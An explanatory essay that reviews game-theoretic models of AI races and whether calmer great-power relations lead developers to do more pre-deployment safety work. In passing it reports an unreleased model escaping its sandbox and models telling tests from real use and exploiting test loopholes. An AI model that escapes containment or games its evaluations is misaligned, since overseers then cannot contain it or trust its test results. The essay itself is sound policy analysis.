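# International rivalry and AI safety: does a calmer world make developers put safety before deployment?

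## What does it mean to say that a calm world makes AI developers safer?

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. The term includes systems far beyond human ability, which researchers call superintelligence. The companies trying to build advanced AI expect it soon. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from company leaders that ranged from 2026 (Anthropic) to 2030 (Google DeepMind). Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and relations between the two countries have soured. Many people worry that this hostility makes the technology more dangerous, because developers who fear that the other side will get there first will hurry and skip checks. On this view, calm between the great powers, the states with worldwide interests and the military strength to defend them,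 would let developers take more care.

The argument that a calm world makes AI developers safer is plausible, but it combines several claims about states, companies and budgets, some of which could be true while others are false. Testing it requires knowing what developers do before they deploy a system, what that costs them, and what kind of calm would change their decisions.

### Deployment and safety effort

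A developer is whoever builds an AI system and decides when to use it, whether a company, a state or a joint project. Deployment means putting the system to use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence prepared for governments, counts both public release and a developer's use of a system for its own purposes as deployment. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call the second kind internal deployment and separate it from development because the system is already doing useful work, though only for the organisation that made it.

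Release dates alone don't show how cautious a developer is, because it could postpone every public launch and still be racing at full speed internally. Companies often use versions with weaker safeguards internally, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and they can let those models read private code or start training runs. Kwon and Casper also point out that a company that uses its best system for AI research is shaping the products it will sell next. Stix and colleagues expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally first, perhaps for the systems' whole working lives. They see a winner-takes-all dynamic in this, because automated research gives the most help to the company that is already ahead.

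Safety effort is the time, staff and computing power that a developer spends before deployment on finding and reducing a system's dangers. Developers test whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and they hire "red teams" to attack the model to find failures. They also build safeguards, such as monitoring software and sealed-off computing environments. They may promise to stop or add protections if a model passes a set threshold of capability, or they may release it to a small group before everyone else. A newer practice is the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about the risk a system poses. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats such cases as a goal, because AI systems are harder to reason about than aircraft or nuclear plants.

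Much of this work aims to prevent loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Bengio and colleagues, reviewing evidence up to December 2025, judged that existing systems could not cause this but were improving at relevant skills, such as working without supervision. They also found that reliable testing had become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Careful developers therefore need more effort to learn as much as they used to.

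### What care costs

A developer can move fast and be careful at the same time only to some extent. The people who know how to test the current model are often the ones who could be building the next, and both jobs use the same chips.

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 gives some figures for the time and computing power that safety measures can take. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company slowed its training of new models after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain it). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, with the largest planned run still on hold in mid-August. Engineers had to rebuild the research environment, and monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the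 monitored models. By November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before it could go to outsiders. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the new requirements slow its releases.

These are one company's figures about itself, and they come from an emergency. They do show that the trade-off between speed and safety is real and, at least in that case, fairly large. They don't support the idea that international calm makes developers more careful, since a security failure prompted the company to act. The trade-off can also change. OpenAI expects its models to take over most security work soon, which might reduce the resources that safety requires, and a company that can trust its models can also use them for more things.

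### The claim, link by link

A race, in the sense that matters here, is a competition in which arriving first brings a large advantage and competitors can gain speed by cutting safety effort. Calm means low hostility between the major powers and a low expectation of war between them. The claim then runs:

1. Calm lowers each side's fear of what would happen if its rival succeeded first.
2. With less to fear from coming second, developers and their governments see less reward in coming first.
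3. A lower reward for speed frees time, staff and computing power that would otherwise go into the race.
4. Developers spend what they have gained on safety before deployment, and not on something else.

Each of these links can fail.

Governments may fear a rival's AI even when relations are calm. Advanced AI may take years to build, and a government that trusts its rival today can still worry about who will be in charge there when the system is ready. The technology itself could also cause fear, since a country on good terms with its neighbours might still panic at a foreign system able to disable its nuclear arsenal.

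Even where fear of a rival fades, the rewards for being first may stay as large as before. A company that expects the first advanced system to capture an enormous market has a reason to hurry that a peace treaty would not remove. So does a scientist who wants the credit or a president who wants the prestige.

Even if the prize also shrinks, people at the developer won't necessarily have more time. If a government was funding the work because it feared a rival, calm may end that funding, and the safety team could lose its budget too. Private investors may still want their returns on the old schedule.

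A developer with spare resources, such as six extra months, could use them for testing, but it could also use them to train a bigger model, add features or pay its shareholders. Or it could test the system, find it safer than expected, and therefore give it more dangerous work, which economists call risk compensation.

Each link can hold to some degree, so the claim can be partly true. But even small losses add up. If each link passed on four-fifths of the effect it received, only about two-fifths of the original change would reach the safety team. Someone could reasonably find every step plausible and still expect a small effect.

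The claim is that the same developer, with an equally dangerous system, would do more safety work before deployment if relations between the great powers were calmer. It would be supported if, after relations improved, developers whose commercial position had not changed tested for longer, began internal use later or gave safeguards a larger share of computing power. Unchanged schedules after such an improvement would be evidence against it. Clean comparisons are scarce because systems grow more capable while relations shift, and more capable systems need more safety work regardless of relations. The claim concerns only how careful developers are, which is one part of how dangerous the world is.

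### Four things people call stability

Arguments about a "stable" world often go wrong because people use the word differently. It may mean friendly relations, the absence of war, a balance of threats, or one side's secure lead.

The claim depends on friendly relations between governments. When governments expect decent treatment from each other, a rival's success is little worse than a disappointment. *Great power conflict*, a research profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives two approximate examples of such relations: much of the nineteenth century after Napoleon, when the European powers managed their disputes together, and the years after the Soviet Union fell.

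The absence of war is a much weaker condition, because countries at peace can still fear a rival's success, and the claim is that this fear drives developers to hurry. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly during the Cold War, but their fear of each other's success was very high, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986.

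A balance of threats keeps the peace by making war ruinous for whoever starts it. Nuclear deterrence is the standard example. It may work very well, but it relies on fear, so it can't be expected to lower fear in the way the claim requires. This doesn't rule out threats slowing AI development in some other way.

A secure lead for one side is different from low hostility, because a front-runner that nobody can catch has time to be careful even if everyone hates it. Some Americans argued along these lines that the United States should keep a monopoly on military nanotechnology to prevent conflict. But such a lead may terrify the side that is behind, giving it a strong reason to cut corners. The lead also has to last, and its size is hard to judge from outside.

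Any of these conditions can hold without the others. A politician could describe a world as stable even if it had no war, no friendship and a narrow lead. So the claim that a calm world makes AI developers safer gets very little support from evidence that deterrence prevented war between the superpowers, or from the care taken by a company with a two-year lead.

### Where the claim came from

Brian Tomasik gave an early version of this claim in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), an essay he revised until 2016. He thought powerful militaries were unlikely to leave advanced AI in private hands indefinitely, and he cited the Manhattan Project and the space race as signs of what the American government can do when it tries. If governments develop AI, hostility between them directly affects how it is built. A hostile government is more inclined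 to want AI as a weapon, and it will skimp on safety to improve its odds of winning, a point Tomasik took from an early formal model of an AI race. At the opposite extreme, he wrote, if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won, there would be no point in racing.

Tomasik was less sure of the rest of the argument than people who repeat it tend to be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested that competing teams would fail to share what they learned about controlling AI. Tomasik replied that they would also fail to share what they learned about making it more capable, so rivalry might slow both, and he could not tell which effect was larger. He also thought that a race between governments could easily be preferable to one among a dozen private companies, which might find coordination impossible. This last point has held up better than his starting premise. Companies are building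 the leading systems, so one government's fear of another can now affect safety testing schedules only by influencing company leaders' decisions.

About a decade later Stephen Clare, who was also a lead writer of the 2026 international review, made the case more generally in the 80,000 Hours profile. He argues that high international tension would make the coming decades quite a bit more worrying, even if no war followed. Tension speeds up work on new weapons, makes it harder for countries to cooperate on shared problems, and leads commanders to mistake accidents for attacks. He calls it an existential risk factor, meaning something that makes several other catastrophes more likely, whether or not it causes one by itself. AI is one of his examples. Tense relations could lead countries to neglect safety to develop the technology faster, and leaders who fear domination by a rival may race ahead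 despite the dangers.

Clare's argument is persuasive about tension in general but weaker on AI developers. His Cold War evidence mostly concerns how many weapons the superpowers built and how close they came to using them. The closest it comes to a careless developer is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which continued after the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons and whose accidental releases killed dozens of people. He also notes that a race for AI can worsen relations. That complicates any test, because when high tension and hasty development occur together, either might have caused the other.

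Researchers who study the wider subject acknowledge that they are unsure how large these effects are. Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, written to guide donors, describes rivalry between great powers as a root cause of catastrophic risk, acting through war, accidents and the spread of dangerous technology. It says more intense competition is likely to raise the risk along most of these routes, but that even the direction of some effects is uncertain. One possible reason is that frightened governments build defences as well as weapons, and some defences also protect against accidents.

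### The main objections

- Companies race one another for customers and investment, so calm between states might leave most of the pressure where it is.
- Developers who feel safer may take bigger risks and use up the gain.
- Countries on good terms may share discoveries that make AI more capable, which would bring the danger closer.
- Rivals may agree on safety rules only when something has alarmed them.
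- The threat of sabotage or retaliation might slow development more than goodwill would.
- If one contender would use advanced AI far worse than another, it may matter more who wins than how careful the winner was.

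## Why would fear of a rival lead a developer to cut safety?

Even a developer that isn't reckless may cut safety if it thinks a better chance of coming first is worth a slightly higher chance of disaster. The more it fears its rival, the more risk it will accept. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents this trade-off as a short mathematical model, which much of the later theory of AI races extends or disputes. The model represents enmity as a single number, so one can lower that number, keep everything else the same and see whether developers become more careful, which is rarely possible with historical cases.

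### The rules of the race

A number of teams, n, compete to build the first advanced AI. Each has a capability c, meaning its skill at building AI, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Adding 0.1 of safety therefore sets a team back as much as losing 0.1 of capability.

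The winner switches on its system. With probability s the system works, and with probability 1 − s it causes a disaster that harms everyone. A team gets 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system works. The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. (Some teams might even prefer the disaster, but the model leaves them out.)

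A team's enmity, e, equals the highest risk of disaster it would accept to turn certain defeat by a perfectly safe rival into certain victory. An enmity of 0.5 is already extreme, because a team with that value would accept a 50% chance of disaster to keep the rival from winning.

µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners, because safety only runs from 0 to 1. If µ is 10, two teams typically differ in skill by more than 3, so dropping every precaution, which gains a team only 1, usually won't change the result. If µ is 0.1, almost any team can overtake any other by being a little less careful.

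Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. Teams might reach it gradually, each reducing its safety precautions a little in response to the others.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this position, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. All the teams face the same decision, so they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

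When one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its score rises by ε, so it overtakes the leading rival if that rival was ahead by less than ε. The chance of this is ε/µ, however many teams there are. Adding teams makes a close finish at the top more likely but makes this team less likely to be in second place, and the two effects cancel out.

If the team wins, its system works with probability s, so its expected payoff is s. If a rival wins with the same precautions, the team's expected payoff is (1 − e)s. Winning is therefore worth es more than losing, and the cut brings an expected gain of ε × es/µ.

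The cut also has a cost. With probability 1/n the team was going to win anyway, and in that case its system is now less likely to work by ε. The expected cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, so es/µ = 1/n, which gives

s = µ/(en),

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

In the formula, safety rises with µ because cutting corners gains little when skill decides the race. It falls with e because teams have more to gain from overtaking a rival. It also falls with n because a team in a crowded field will probably lose, so its precautions will probably never matter, but it still gains as much by cutting them.

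The teams usually keep some precautions, even when they hate each other, because winning is worth less as everyone's safety falls. A team gains little by beating a rival to a system that will probably fail catastrophically.

### When teams know more

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', weak teams cut safety to improve their chances, and disasters happen when one of them wins. A team with capability c chooses a safety level s = c/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1. Strong teams expect to win without cutting safety, so they can give up part of their advantage to be safer.

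If every team knows every other team's capability, the only capability measure that matters is the gap Δ between the best team and the next. To overtake a front-runner with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to slightly less than s − Δ, which is then the probability that its system works. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, where e is the share of a working system's value that a team loses when its rival builds it. Staying behind is therefore the better choice as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. The front-runner chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if that is lower, because this is the highest safety level that gives the second team no reason to overtake.

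The overall risk is an average over all the capabilities the teams might turn out to have. With two teams and µ = 1, the formulas become short enough to check by hand:

| What the teams know | Probability of disaster | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − 1/(2e), or 0 if this is negative | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 1 − 2/(3(1 + e)) | 67% | 56% | 33% |
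| Everyone's | e − e²/3 | 67% | 42% | 0% |

Reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 eliminates the risk when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The same reduction cuts the risk by 25 percentage points when all capabilities are public, and by 11 points when each team knows only its own.

However, the top row's enmity of 0.5 is the highest level at which the risk is still zero. At 0.6, the risk is already 17%.

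The 33% that remains when enmity has almost vanished looks odd, since teams that don't care who wins should have no reason to hurry. It arises because the teams' scores bunch together. A weak team that became slightly more careful would lose to everyone, including rivals even weaker and more careless than itself, so it may as well try to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model, so that the team with the best score probably, but not certainly, wins. Teams then return to full safety as enmity goes to zero. Luck also changes the original model's best-known result, that teams are safest when they know least.

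### What calm does in the model

In the model, lower enmity between teams never raises the risk of disaster, whatever the teams know. This is the clearest theoretical support for the claim that calm makes developers safer. How much calm helps depends on other features of the race.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 50% to zero with two teams, but only from 80% to 60% with five. If cutting corners matters far more than skill, lowering enmity reduces the risk very little. With two teams and µ = 0.1, the same halving takes the risk from 95% to 90%. Modest improvements in relations can also reduce risk less than proportionally. In the two-team example with µ = 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.75 removes 17 percentage points of risk, and lowering it from 0.75 to 0.5 removes the other 33.

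Doubling µ has the same effect as halving enmity when capabilities are either unknown or public. But µ depends mostly on the technology, and Armstrong and colleagues saw little anyone could do about it except steer research towards methods where taking risks gains less. They thought enmity was easier to change. Nations and groups could build trust, share discoveries, merge their projects or agree on common aims.

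A merger also reduces the number of teams, which usually lowers the risk. But having fewer teams can raise the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk is about 2% with two teams and about 0.5% with five, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or e for real developers. The numbers would also change if capability followed a different distribution or if safety slowed development by more or less than the model assumes. When Armstrong and colleagues published the model in a journal in 2016, they said its practical lessons depended on the results holding up in more realistic models. The direction of the effect matters more than its size, so the main question is whether calm still helps when the assumptions change.

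### Changing the assumptions

The model has a single winner who takes the whole prize. Armstrong took part in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter objected that large technology companies already gain from having the best system so far. If second place is worth something, losing hurts less, and e is lower than in an all-or-nothing race. But a company that competes with every release is tempted to cut corners each time. If companies are competing for customers, calm between governments would do little to reduce that temptation.

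In the model, the losers' carelessness does no harm. That seems wrong for AI, because a developer that is about to lose may still be running dangerous systems internally. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count too, and found that both sides then take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. If the two sides' precautions count equally, luck plays no part, and neither team knows either team's capability, their formula gives a 75% risk in the two-team example at e = 1 and 25% at e = 0.5. Both risks are higher than when only the winner's precautions count, but reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 still lowers the risk by the same 50 percentage points.

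Each team also chooses its level of safety only once. Real developers can change their minds, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026 when it paused some of its training after a security failure. If a company's leaders came to believe their next system could be catastrophic, they might become much more careful late in the race, whatever they thought of their rivals. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, and find that a high enough risk of disaster rules out endless racing.

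The teams in the original model also can't agree to stop. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong, considers two sides that can either build or pause, and neither gains or loses anything if both pause. A side that expects the other to pause will also pause if the risk of disaster outweighs the benefit of winning. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of disaster is enough. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect this calculation, because nobody loses when both sides pause.

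Two bitter enemies could in principle keep to a mutual pause, but neither can be sure that the other is keeping to it. The more a side fears coming second, the more certain it has to be that its rival has stopped. Calm isn't strictly necessary for a pause, but it would help because each side would need less certainty about the other.

The model also has no government that could impose a safety rule. Suppose two teams have e = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows its own or the other's capability. Each chooses s = 0.5, wins half the time and gets 0.25 on average. If a rule forced both to take full precautions, each would still win half the time but would get 0.5 on average. Neither team gains an advantage when both cut corners equally, so even teams that hate each other completely would benefit from a rule that bound them both. Calm might make such a rule easier to negotiate, but if the rule worked,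 the teams would be safe even if they remained just as hostile.

### Where enmity comes from

The most doubtful assumption behind the claim about calm is that enmity is fixed and equal on both sides. Enmity is a belief about what a rival would do after winning, which can be mistaken and changes with the rival's behaviour. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one side races, the other becomes more likely to race as well. A government that hurries out of fear may therefore give its rival a reason to hurry, leaving both with more to fear. This makes calm more valuable than the model suggests, because a small reduction in enmity could lead to further reductions, but it also makes calm easier to lose.

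Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity has two sources. One is existing rivalry. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. The other is how much the technology would change the balance of power. Even bitter enemies are unlikely to take many risks in developing a new fighter jet, because coming second would hurt them only a little.

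Calmer relations reduce rivalry but don't change the stakes, so officials may still dread losing to a country they get on with quite well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. In the model, that attitude means an enmity (e) of at least 0.1. As systems become more powerful, e could rise even while relations improve.

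Contracts might lower the stakes where diplomacy can't. Under a windfall clause, a developer commits to giving away a large part of any extremely large profits, which leaves it with less reason to race for them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* models competing companies that can make this commitment and finds that they benefit from joining under a wide range of conditions, and join more often when the competition is more dangerous. The commitment has to be credible, though, and it doesn't reassure a government that is more worried about a rival's army than its profits.

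A worse disaster should also lower enmity, since e measures how bad losing is relative to catastrophe. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disputes that this would restrain developers. In Tan's model, the first to deploy takes nearly everything, and a developer that waits suffers the same catastrophe if its rival's system fails, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to wait or deploy. This describes a developer well if it is sure its rival will deploy and be just as careless, but it is less convincing where a developer's own precautions change the odds of catastrophe, as the winner's do in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

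### When any developer can cause the disaster

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models the danger differently. Each player develops its own version of a risky technology and chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on it. If any player goes beyond a critical level, which nobody knows in advance, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The risk therefore depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions.

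If there is no catastrophe, the players compete, and looser restrictions make a player stronger. A player's chance of winning is its own x^α divided by the sum of all players' x^α. The exponent α is the decisiveness of the race. When α is close to 0, all players have nearly equal chances, and when it is very large, the strongest player almost always wins. A player gets −1 in a catastrophe, 0 if it loses and π if it wins. In the earlier model's terms, π equals e/(1 − e), where e is enmity, so a π of 0.1 corresponds to an enmity of about 0.09.

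A player that is more careful than the others protects nobody, because the least careful player determines the level of danger. It may as well loosen its restrictions to match the others. All the players therefore end up equally careful, even if some want to win much more than others. Total recklessness is always one possible equilibrium, since one player's restraint is useless once everyone else has abandoned theirs. Polborn focuses on the safest equilibrium.

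Suppose that risk rises in proportion to x. With N players, the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is then

1 / [1 + (N²/(N − 1)) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)],

unless the players reach the loosest possible level first. For two players with π = 0.1, this comes to 7% when α is 3 and 42% when α is 30.

The second figure is alarming because these players barely care about winning. Each would accept a risk of no more than about 9% to turn certain defeat into certain victory, yet together they run a risk of 42%, so either would be better off losing to a safe rival. In the earlier example, two teams with enmity this low would have taken full precautions if they knew neither their own capability nor their rival's. Polborn's result is a serious problem for the view that calm is enough, because a decisive race can be very dangerous even between players with little to fear from each other.

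Calmer relations still reduce the risk. Halving π to 0.05 lowers it from 7% to about 4% in the less decisive race and from 42% to 27% in the more decisive one. But a developer that expected a small advantage to decide the outcome would remain dangerous even if relations improved greatly.

The two models differ on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model they usually do, because each team's precautions are less likely to matter. In Polborn's model, a player that goes further than the rest always adds to the danger, but going further is less likely to win when there are more rivals. Two players are therefore the worst case, provided that neither values winning more than it fears catastrophe. With five players, the 42% falls to 32%. Polborn later co-wrote a paper with the opposite result. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita,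 Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed. The theory gives no general answer on whether a race between two great powers is safer than one among many developers.

In Polborn's model, easing rivalry lowers the risk only if it reassures the player that values winning most. That player sets the level of danger for everyone, because it has the strongest reason to go further and the others have no reason to hold back once it does. If two governments made peace but one company remained willing to do almost anything to win, the risk would stay the same.

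## Do the gap between rivals and what they know of each other change the answer?

A developer that doubts whether its system is safe can wait and study it further. The appeal of waiting depends on whether the developer is ahead or behind and on what it knows about its rival's progress. The simplest race models leave out waiting, so they can't show whether a calmer world still helps when developers learn over time or when one has fallen behind.

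### A race in which states can wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology and decide in each period whether to use it yet. The paper was still a working draft in 2026, so its details may change.

Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and moves up by chance. A state at the first level can deploy a weak version of the technology or wait. At the second level it can deploy a strong version, deploy a weak version that it now understands better, or wait. A state at the third level has mastered the technology and can deploy it without danger.

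Before mastery, an attempt to deploy can win the race, cause a disaster that harms both states, or achieve nothing, in which case the race goes on. A disaster is more likely when a state deploys the strongest version it can build than when it deploys a weaker one. If both states deploy in the same period, the one with the stronger version goes first, and if it wins, the race ends before the other state can do any damage.

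The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 in a disaster, so enmity, e, means the same as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

The danger depends on the gap in knowledge between the states, how much safety they must give up for performance, and how badly they want to avoid losing. When the model allows several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues pick the safest, so their results apply to rivals that manage to settle on the least dangerous one.

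### How much calm helps when states can wait

The table below comes from working through the model with the values that Stafford and colleagues use in their charts. One state starts at the second level of knowledge and its rival at the first, and each has a 25% chance each period of moving up. A state at the second level that deploys the weak version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. Attempts achieve nothing half the time with the weak version and 5% of the time with the strong version. The left-hand column varies the danger of deploying the strongest version a state can build, and the other columns give the chance that the race ends in disaster.

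| Risk from deploying the strongest version | e = 0.6 | e = 0.3 | e = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 11% | 0% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% | 0% |
| 22% | 24% | 4% | 0% |
| 35% | 8% | 4% | 0% |

Lower enmity doesn't make the outcome worse in any row, and Stafford and colleagues report the same for their model in general. Enmity is the only one of their main factors whose effect is always in the same direction.

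But the benefit comes in jumps. In the top two rows, halving enmity from 0.6 to 0.3 does not reduce the danger, because both states deploy the strongest version they have at either level. In the third row, it removes most of the danger. The laggard (the state that is behind) stops trying to deploy early, the leader also waits, and if the laggard catches up, both use the weak version. Halving enmity again removes the rest of the danger, because both states wait until one has mastered the technology.

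Low enmity makes waiting attractive. Two evenly matched states that both wait each expect to win half the time, which is worth −e/2. If one of them instead deploys the weak version early, the attempt settles the race with probability p, which includes a probability d of disaster. Compared with waiting, that state gains pe/2 and loses d. With the values in the table, p is 50% and d is 5%, so deploying early is better only if enmity is above 0.2.

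The jumps would be smoother if the states had more than two versions to choose from. Even so, if relations between two countries improved a little and their developers carried on as before, that would be only weak evidence against the claim that calm makes developers safer, because the improvement might have been too small to reach the point at which behaviour changes.

### The laggard's gamble

In this model, a close race can be safer or more dangerous than one with a clear leader, although people often assume that close races are the most dangerous. The effect depends largely on the enmity between the rivals.

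For a laggard that is sure to lose if it waits, waiting is worth −e, where e is its enmity. If it deploys its weak technology now, it has a probability p of settling the race, by either winning or causing a disaster. Deploying is better than waiting if e × p is greater than d, the probability of disaster. As an invented example, suppose deploying has a 10% chance of disaster and a 10% chance of winning. The laggard will then deploy if its enmity is above 0.5. That threshold falls to 0.25 if its chance of winning is 30%, and rises to about 0.91 if its chance is only 1%.

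The pattern is similar in the full model, where a laggard might also catch up by waiting. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that if enmity is moderate or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up, so the race becomes more dangerous as the gap closes. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners and takes the risk. Catching up then lowers the shared risk, because the laggard can get the same performance from a technology it understands better. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found a similar tendency among people playing a race game.

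A laggard that gambles can also make the leader less careful. In the table's second row, with enmity at 0.3, the leader would use only the weak version if it could count on the laggard to wait. Because the laggard won't wait, the leader deploys the strong version in the hope of ending the race first. The laggard's behaviour makes the leader's caution less useful, even though the leader hates losing no more than before.

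This complicates policies that hold a rival back. In 2022 the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. If the two countries are very hostile, then under the model such restrictions make the race safer if they put China out of contention, but more dangerous if they leave it a short distance behind. Stafford and colleagues warn against drawing a general rule from this about whether to help or hinder a rival that is behind. They suggest that reducing enmity may work better, for example through institutions that help rivals trust each other.

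Calm gives the laggard less reason to gamble, but it could also close the gap if friendlier countries share more of what they know. With enmity at 0.3 and a 22% risk from the strongest version, the chance of disaster is 4% while one state is behind and 9% once the two are tied at the second level of knowledge. Better relations can therefore lose part of their benefit if they give the laggard access to the leader's methods, though 9% is still far below the 24% for the same race at an enmity of 0.6.

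### When safer technology leads to bolder use

Safety research can backfire in this model through risk compensation, in which people take more risk because a technology has become safer. Suppose research cuts the risk of deploying the strongest version from 22% to 16%. The chance that the race ends in disaster then falls from 24% to 17% at an enmity of 0.6, but rises from 4% to 17% at an enmity of 0.3.

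The hostile states were already deploying the strongest version they had, so making it safer reduces the risk. The calmer states were holding back because that version was too dangerous, and the research removed that reason. Stafford and colleagues conclude that when enmity is lower, safety has to improve more before the overall risk falls.

In the model, risk compensation can cancel the advantage of calm, but it never leaves calmer states worse off than hostile ones with the same technology. At 16% the two pairs of states face the same risk, and at 22% the calmer pair is far safer.

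It does mean that the benefits of calm and of safety research don't simply add up. If enmity fell from 0.6 to 0.3 while research cut the risk from 22% to 16%, the chance of disaster would fall from 24% to 17%, but calm alone would have cut it to 4%. In a race that started in the bottom row of the table, the chance of disaster could even rise after both changes, from 8% to 17%. The research would cause that rise, because it would also take the chance to 17% if the states stayed hostile.

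Further safety improvements eventually lower the risk at any level of enmity, because once states are willing to deploy their strongest version in every situation, they can't become any less cautious. How far the risk falls depends on the numbers used. At an enmity of 0.3, making the strongest version as safe as the weak one would reduce the chance of disaster to about 5%, which is still slightly higher than when the strong version was too dangerous to use.

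Calmer relations may well lead developers to do more safety work before deployment, which is all that the claim about calm requires. But people usually care about the claim because they expect that work to make disasters less likely, and some of it may instead make developers willing to deploy systems that they otherwise wouldn't.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share safety findings with rival powers until the findings are good enough to reduce the risk substantially, or work on making weaker versions of AI systems safer so that states prefer them. Following this advice is hard because it requires knowing which systems a rival is holding back and how close it is to using them. The advice is also less compelling when a developer already deploys its strongest systems as soon as they are ready, because those systems are dangerous whether or not researchers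 share their findings.

### How much a small lead is worth

How much safety a developer will give up also depends on how likely a small advantage is to win the race. The model of Emery-Xu and colleagues represents this with a number m, called decisiveness, which plays much the same role as the exponent in Polborn's model. As in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a developer's performance is its capability minus its safety. Its chance of winning is

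1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is its own performance minus its rival's. The lower m is, the more luck matters.

The effect on safety is easiest to see when two developers know they are level and only the winner's precautions matter. Starting from equal safety s, a tiny cut ε raises a developer's chance of winning by mε/4. Winning is worth es more than losing. Half the time the developer would have won anyway, so the cut costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost are equal when

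s = 2/(me),

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The table uses invented values of m and e.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Risk of disaster between level rivals, e = 0.5 | Same, e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 73% | 60% | 20% |
| 50 | 99% | 92% | 84% |

Calm makes the most difference in the middle row. When luck mostly decides the race, cutting safety gains so little that even fairly hostile developers take full precautions. When a tiny lead almost guarantees a win, developers still have a strong reason to cut corners even if their enmity is halved.

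Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, including when developers don't know each other's capabilities. The exceptions are small. In their simulations with public capabilities, risk rises steeply at first as decisiveness (m) increases, then declines slightly once m is above about 20.

Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low when a field is new and researchers don't know which approach will work, and to rise as the remaining steps become clearer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses the same kind of curve, and there too a small advantage matters more as uncertainty about the technology shrinks. If so, a race could become more dangerous as it nears its end, even if relations between rivals stay the same. Developers that can predict how much more computing power will improve a model may already be in a fairly decisive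 race.

Their main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending far more and taking more risks. But the United States had also entered the war by then, so enmity and decisiveness rose together, and we can't tell from this example which did more to change American behaviour.

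### Seeing how far a rival has got

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness about capabilities has opposite effects depending on how far apart the rivals are. They compare races in which capabilities are public with races in which each state knows only its own. States that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are nearly level cut safety drastically, because a small cut could decide the race.

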